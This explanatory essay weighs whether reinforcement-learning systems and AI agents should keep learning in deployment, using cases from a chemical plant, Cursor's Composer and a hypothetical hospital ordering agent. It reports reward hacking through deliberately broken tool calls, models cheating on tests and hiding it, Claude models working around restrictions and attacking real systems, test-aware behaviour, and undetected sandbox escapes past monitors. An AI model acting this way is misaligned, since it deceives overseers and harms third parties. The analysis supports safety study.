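In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR used reinforcement learning for 35 days to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant. The column produced butadiene for synthetic rubber. Changes in the weather disrupted the process too much for conventional automatic controls, so operators had been adjusting two valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the AI kept the product up to standard with essentially no human intervention. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business, formally adopted the system the following year and said it used 40% less steam than manual control.

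This policy learned in a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked the policy against past and live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered its valve settings by hand before the companies let it move the valves itself. The plant's interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place throughout.

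Yokogawa's accounts differ slightly on what happened next. In its 2023 announcement, the company said that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that it had revised the model using data from the plant, and that the new version began work after the shutdown, in April 2022. Under either account, this is a frozen policy that changes only when engineers replace it, although Yokogawa calls it a "self-learning AI control model". A plant employee also said that if the next model didn't work, they could go "right back" to the current one.

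Even a fixed policy made the operators uneasy at first. During the 35 days, several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They grew comfortable with it over time, which would probably have been harder if the policy had kept changing.

Yokogawa has since installed several reinforcement learning controllers at a gas plant in Fadhili, Saudi Arabia, where they help remove acid gases. It again trained them in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity, according to Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the system and was still evaluating it when it published these figures.

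### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor first used live learning for Tab, its autocomplete feature, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Jackson and colleagues reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and see 30% fewer unwanted ones.

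Few developers have enough users to copy this. In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the team behind the training software RLinf describes an attempt in which it had to use another language model to score the suggestions. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this is weak evidence that programmers would benefit, because a language model supplied both the reward and the final score. The team suggests trying live training first on users who volunteer for it.

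### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding model, can search a project, change many files and run commands. Most of its reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company added live training because the simulation leaves out the user. Jackson and colleagues explained in March 2026 that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Federico Cassano of Cursor gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment, and it behaves differently there.

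Each round of live training has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs automated tests to look for significant regressions. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
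5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, called a checkpoint, and collects data from it for the next round.

A round takes about five hours. Individual reactions are a noisy guide to quality, so each update needs a very large number of them.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on real users. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, users who had kept 800 of every 1,000 edits would now keep about 818. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. Live training also uses reactions like kept edits and dissatisfied messages to set rewards, so these two measures provide little independent evidence of better code. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

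### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also led to two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty.

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. The expected reward for trying is

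0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call effectively scored zero, which was better than the score for a failed attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call loses 1 point, just as a failed attempt does, attempting the task always scores at least as well.

The second case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking when the request was clear. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

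### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any flaw in how a company collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users object when the software doesn't work. Those objections turn each attempted hack into "a bug report", whereas a model that cheats in a simulator simply gets a higher score.

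The second hack only partly supports this. Cursor says it found the hack through its monitoring, not through user complaints. A programmer who received an unnecessary question might have answered it, and could not have seen that Composer was editing less across the service.

The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". If it does not, users can reveal the mismatch only if they notice it and react in a way that Cursor measures.

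Composer usually gets feedback from users within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is fast enough to catch code that won't run, but many programming errors take longer to appear. Suppose Composer can write a login page in two ways. Users keep the quick version 90% of the time, but one in 20 quick versions has a security flaw. They keep the careful version 85% of the time, and it has no such flaws. A reward based on kept edits favours the quick version. If an attacker finds a flaw after 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions of Composer by then, all trained on rewards that counted the flawed page as a success.

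Some flaws go unnoticed, or nobody traces them to the edit that caused them. The people harmed may be customers whose accounts were exposed, and they never had a chance to reject the code.

Cursor's products suggest that late errors are common enough to matter. In September 2026 it released one bot that watches for faults after new code goes into use and another that looks for security flaws in existing code (Lalkaka, *Bots for the last mile*). This shows that an edit users keep may still be faulty, but not that live training causes the faults, since code written by people has them too. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that checking is becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-assisted programming. If users have less time to check each edit, keeping it becomes a weaker sign of quality.

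Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for errors that annoy a user within the hour, but not for errors that appear later. Cursor could delay part of the reward until the code had run for a few weeks without problems, but that part of the training would then be weeks behind.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). It renamed the product Grok Build in December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). It is not clear whether the five-hour cycle has continued under the new owner.

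### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the four main cases. The distillation column is included as a contrast, because its policy does not learn in service.

| | Google's data centres | Campus and shopping centre | Distillation column | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in service | Apparently, at an unstated pace | Daily | None | As often as every five hours |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Usually, by changing the settings | Usually, by changing the settings | Settings can change back, but spoiled product is a loss | Usually before the code is in use, less easily afterwards |
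| Speed of feedback | Minutes | Minutes | Continuous sensor readings | Usually within an hour, but much later for hidden faults |
| Range of actions | Cooling settings in a narrow range | 12 settings with 59 fixed limits | Two valves | Almost any code, and commands on a computer |
| Fallback | Rule-based controls | Rule-based controls | Ordinary plant controls and manual operation | The user rejects or reverses the edit |
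| Who bears the harm | Google and users of its services | Owners and occupants | The company and its workers | The programmer, then anyone who relies on the software |
| Tests before an update | Not disclosed | Tests of predicted cause and effect | Simulation, plant data and operators' judgement | Automated coding tests |

In the cases with live learning, such as Lyft's matches and messages about toothbrushing, most mistakes do little harm and their results appear quickly. But the distillation column also has quick feedback and a short list of actions, so these conditions alone aren't enough to make engineers choose live learning.

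Teams also seem to need a reason to run reinforcement learning live. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator and their logs contained too little variation, while Cursor could not simulate its users well. Yokogawa could build a simulator from the plant's design, so it had less to gain from experimenting on the plant. Medicine mostly lacks good simulators too, but mistakes there can kill. Mistakes by self-driving cars can also kill, and the makers of those cars do have simulators.

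A narrow range of actions helps but is apparently not essential. The cooling systems could choose only from settings that satisfied a series of limits. Composer can write almost any code, and no comparable list of limits could define which code is safe. Its main safeguard after release is the user, who may check less carefully as the model improves, just as supervisors of other automated systems do.

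These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, nearly all described by the companies that ran them, and companies have less reason to publish failed trials. The conditions can also change as a product develops. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But a finished result also contains more code to check, so users may miss more of its faults.

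## Do the same reasons apply to AI agents?

Cursor's Composer is an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. Companies train many such agents partly by reinforcement learning, and they have to decide whether an agent should keep learning once customers depend on it. One guide is what carmakers, hospitals and aviation authorities already do. Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and call it revealed preference. Revealed caution is the equivalent for risk: a judgement inferred from what practitioners do instead of what they say. Applied to agents, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

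1. Practitioners with experience of serious harm avoid live learning.
2. They avoid it for good safety reasons.
3. Those reasons also hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning.
4. So these agents should not learn live in high-stakes work.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that the benefits of live learning don't outweigh its risks.

### What other industries' caution is evidence of

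Practitioners in safety-critical industries mostly avoid live learning, except in work where mistakes do little harm. But they have long experience of crashes and overdoses and very little of live learning, so their caution is based mostly on prediction. Their predictions deserve some weight, because people who have investigated many failures are probably good at foreseeing others. But nobody can test these predictions if caution stops everyone from collecting results.

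Companies may also freeze their policies for reasons other than safety, such as liability. Liability overlaps with safety, because a company that pays for injuries has a motive to prevent them, but it doesn't give all harms equal weight. Suppose live learning would prevent ten deaths a year across a fleet and cause two others. The families of the two could sue, while nobody could identify the ten people who survived. A company that considered only lawsuits would freeze the policy, even though live learning would save a net eight lives a year.

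Training in simulation may also work better than training on the road. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week would need almost five years to cover the distance that Apple's self-play policy practised in under ten days, so a carmaker would want to train in simulation even if crashes hurt nobody. Limited computing hardware in the car is another reason, because the large models that Waymo uses as teachers don't fit there. Regulation is a weaker explanation, as the case of the American robotaxis showed.

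The trading firms are the most awkward case for the argument, because they seem to avoid live learning even though their mistakes injure nobody. If commercial reasons are enough to stop a trading firm, they may be enough to stop a carmaker, whether or not it also has good safety reasons. The fact that these industries avoid live learning is therefore weak evidence that it is dangerous. The engineering reasons are much better evidence, because anyone can examine them and ask whether they apply to agents.

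### Exploration, testing, reward and feedback

Exploration is in some ways less dangerous for an AI agent than for a car. A developer can let the agent break a copy of an entire computer, then discard the copy. Much of an agent's real work is also reversible; for example, a programmer can undo a bad edit. And an agent has already learned from text that deleting a customer database is harmful, so it doesn't have to learn this by trial and error.

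But an agent can try far more things. Lyft's algorithm only chooses among possible matches, while an agent with a command line can do almost anything a person could do at a keyboard, including things that affect strangers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's own systems. UK AISI reported that the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Wayve's car explored by adding small random changes to its steering, so a bad experiment could make it wobble, whereas an agent's bad experiment can be a competent plan that nobody thought to forbid.

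Agents are easier to retest than cars, because a developer can run thousands of stored tasks on a new version overnight. A popular agent also builds up a record quickly. A version that handles 2 million tasks a day completes about 417,000 in five hours. If none of them fails seriously, the same bound that applies to cars puts the serious failure rate below about one in 139,000. But the developer may not know whether any failed, because an error in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed in a way that a car crash cannot. The need for fresh evidence on each version is therefore a weaker objection to online learning for agents whose failures are immediately obvious, but it is as strong for other agents as it is for cars.

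Rewards are a bigger problem for agents than for cars. An agent's reward often depends on whether a user or a grading program accepts the task as done. Users can approve of poor work, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed, and so can grading programs. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked.

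Cheating can also spread from one kind of task to another. In the November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments from the development of the company's Claude models. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does. This spread has no obvious equivalent in cars, since the driving policy that swerved around red lights in the Tartu simulator had learned a trick that works only at red lights.

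Feedback loops are also worse, because an agent can influence the people who score it, as a chatbot can, and also writes documents and code that it may later read or train on. Outsiders who can email an agent that learns live can also try to influence what it learns.

The engineering reasons therefore apply to agents, but more strongly in some cases than in others. They only weakly support banning live learning from errors that a programmer sees within the hour. They apply more strongly to agents than to cars when the reward depends on someone's impression of the work, or when a mistake stays hidden for weeks.

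### Adapting with frozen weights

Most agents in use today have frozen weights, but they still learn a lot by trial and error within a task. For example, an agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different one. This isn't live learning, because the rule that maps observations to actions stays the same while the record of what has happened grows. The agent loses what it learned when the task ends, so a bad habit cannot spread. During the task, though, its experiments can do as much harm as those of an agent that learns permanently. The model that tried to get into AISI's systems, for instance, was adapting only within a task.

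Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose an agent in an accounts department finds that payment requests of $1,000 or more wait two days for a manager's approval, while smaller ones go through at once. It splits a $4,500 invoice into five requests of $900 and notes that this works. The next month, it splits every large invoice. The results of its own actions in service have changed its behaviour, but an inspector who checked only the model's version number would not see the change.

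For practical purposes, this is live learning, even though no parameter has changed and nobody defined a numerical reward. Notes have a large advantage over weights because people can read them. A manager who found the line about splitting invoices could delete it, which would probably end the habit. The notes also normally stay with one customer.

However, if 500 customers each have an agent that keeps notes, those agents soon become 500 different systems. Testing an agent with an empty memory only shows how it behaves before it has taken any notes. Its place on the four-step scale depends on whether a person reviews the notes before the agent can use them. If so, the arrangement is close to a gated update. If the agent instead reads and writes notes freely, its behaviour changes continuously.

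### What Claude did without learning

An agent with frozen weights can still act outside its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unwanted action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), one form contained an invented tip to the police. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but stopped giving models web access in its internal tests.

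None of these actions depended on a change to the weights, so a ban on live learning would not have prevented them. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction it met during a task instead of stopping.

A more serious case occurred during AISI's tests in July 2026. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

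AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation and ran the model in it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

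Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity that found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is only limited reassurance, because the company deliberately searched very widely, and most of the records probably came from tasks with no opportunity to attack anyone.

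People disagree about how much the configuration error was to blame. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's own experiments are evidence against the letter's explanation. When researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for attacks this severe, but the October report shows that milder workarounds also happen during the company's internal use.

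Unchanging versions helped the investigators, as they had in Waymo's school-bus recall. AISI could rerun the same model in the same situation, and Anthropic could change one part of a record and see what difference it made.

### Wide-open jobs and recognisable tests

Waymo could respond to floods by shrinking its cars' operating domain, but many agents don't have a defined one. *The perilous state of frontier AI* points out that developers test agents in bounded environments and then release them into unbounded ones, where they also face deliberate attacks. A customer can define an operating domain by limiting an agent's tools and accounts, but this also removes some of the flexibility that made the agent worth buying.

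Unlike a braking controller, an AI agent can also suspect that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings.

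The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, it could not reserve its good behaviour for tests. The more important question is whether it can tell tests from real conversations and acts on the difference, and there is less evidence about that. Anthropic examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 in an audit and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

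*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model cheats less when told it is being tested. On a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line at the start said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a release test that allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs could pass a model that cheats in about a third of runs when it doesn't know it is being tested.

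In UK AISI's tests, two earlier Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but the institute says it cannot rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. This weakens the safety evidence for every kind of update. With a frozen agent, the developer at least has months to try less recognisable tests on the same version, while an agent that changes every night has to pass quick, repetitive tests, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

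Developers could rely more on monitors after release, but these are getting weaker too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape:

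(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

These models were following instructions to escape, and AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. The monitor also caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps, so monitoring still works against elaborate misbehaviour. But an agent that kept learning after deployment might learn which simple actions the monitor misses.

### How good the evidence is for fixed models

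Even a fixed model's safety is hard to assure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, but it listed among its limitations the possibility that the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

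The review was lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, so later reviews should rest on more evidence.

METR's reasoning is a particular problem for live learning. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do certain things, that assurance is lost as the model becomes more capable, and live learning is meant to make the model more capable while it is in use.

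### The case for letting agents learn

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a prominent case for continual learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that AI that copies human data cannot get much beyond what people already know, and that future agents should instead learn over months or years from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results. A health agent, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

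Silver and Sutton accepted that such agents bring new risks, but also saw safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a frozen one may carry on with a plan that no longer works. People can correct a bad reward gradually as they see its effects. Progress that depends on physical experiments, such as drug trials, is also limited by how long those experiments take.

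Adapting to change is the most convincing of these benefits, and Behdin and colleagues make a similar case against frozen policies. Gradual correction works only if people notice what is wrong, and they are bad at this when an agent pleases them or its mistakes appear late. Most agents now on sale work entirely in software, so the speed of physical experiments does not limit them.

A frozen agent can also keep repeating an error until the next release. Suppose an agent misreads one supplier's date format in one task out of 500. At 100,000 tasks a day, it makes 200 such errors daily, or 18,200 before the next quarterly release. A human clerk would stop after the first complaint. Developers can fix some errors without live learning. They can add an instruction overnight, as OpenAI did to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, or let the agent keep notes that somebody reviews. These remedies work for errors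 that a person can describe in a sentence, but less well for a gradual change in what thousands of customers want.

Test awareness is another argument for training agents in deployment. If an agent behaves differently in simulations, training on real work rewards its behaviour outside them. Cursor gave this as one reason for training Composer on its users. This would not help with misconduct that users never see, but it is an advantage over training only in environments that the agent can recognise.

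### A hospital ordering agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to order its medicines and supplies. The agent reads stock levels, forecasts use and places orders for 2,000 products. Forty of these are medicines that patients could die without, such as norepinephrine. The agent is rewarded for low spending and little waste, and penalised for running out. A bad ordering decision takes about a month to cause a shortage. The table shows what the hospital might require at each step of the scale.

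| How the agent changes | Evidence | Limits | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Replay of past records, then two months of proposals that staff compare with their own orders | Approved suppliers and a daily spending cap | A pharmacist approves each order for a critical medicine |
| Gated update every three months | The same tests again, then a trial at a few hospitals | The same, with the old version ready to restore | The chief pharmacist approves each release |
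| Retraining every night | Automatic tests, scored separately for critical medicines | Reserves stay within 10% of levels that a pharmacist sets | The hospital approves the tests and the range in advance |
| Continuous learning | A comparison with the learning switched on and off | Cheap, easily replaced products only | A committee approves the learning method for a fixed period |

Old records are more useful here than they were for sepsis treatment. The amount of norepinephrine that patients needed last March does not depend on who ordered the stock, so the hospital can check the agent's forecasts against what happened. The records are misleading mainly for periods when stock ran out, because they show what patients received instead of what they needed.

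The spending cap has to be in the purchasing system, where the agent cannot change it. If the cap were only in the agent's instructions, the agent might get round it, much as Claude got round a fee. The hospital also has to review the agent's notes or switch them off. Otherwise an agent that counts as frozen could still learn, through its notes, to split its orders to stay under the cap.

With gated updates, a single hospital cannot collect enough evidence. Tracking 40 medicines over a 90-day trial gives 3,600 medicine-days of data. If none runs out, the upper limit on the shortage rate is one per 1,200 medicine-days, or one a month across the 40 medicines. No hospital would accept that rate, but a clean trial could not rule it out. Fifty hospitals using the same version would lower the limit to one shortage every four years at each hospital. The true limit would be somewhat higher, because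 shortages at different hospitals often have the same cause. The hospitals can pool their evidence only if they all keep the same version for the whole trial.

With nightly retraining, the agent would go through about 30 versions between a bad decision and the shortage it causes. If it learned that smaller reserves save money and cut them by 1% each night, they would be 26% smaller after 30 nights, when the first penalty for a shortage might only just have arrived. The 10% limit would stop the cuts after ten nights. The hospital could also penalise the agent whenever the remaining stock of a medicine falls below two weeks' use, so that it gets feedback before a shortage occurs.

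Continuous learning could suit an agent that orders a hospital's paper towels. The agent could try a cheaper supplier, and a late delivery would be a small nuisance. Even then, a supplier could mislead the agent by filling small orders promptly, then raising its prices once the agent preferred it. The hospital could test the learning by comparing months with it on and months with it off, as Lyft did with hours.

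The hospital might eventually allow faster learning for critical medicines too, because stock is unusually easy to monitor. A simple rule outside the agent could order more norepinephrine whenever less than two weeks' supply remained, whatever the agent had learned. That would prevent most shortages the agent could cause, as long as the stock count was right and suppliers could deliver within two weeks.
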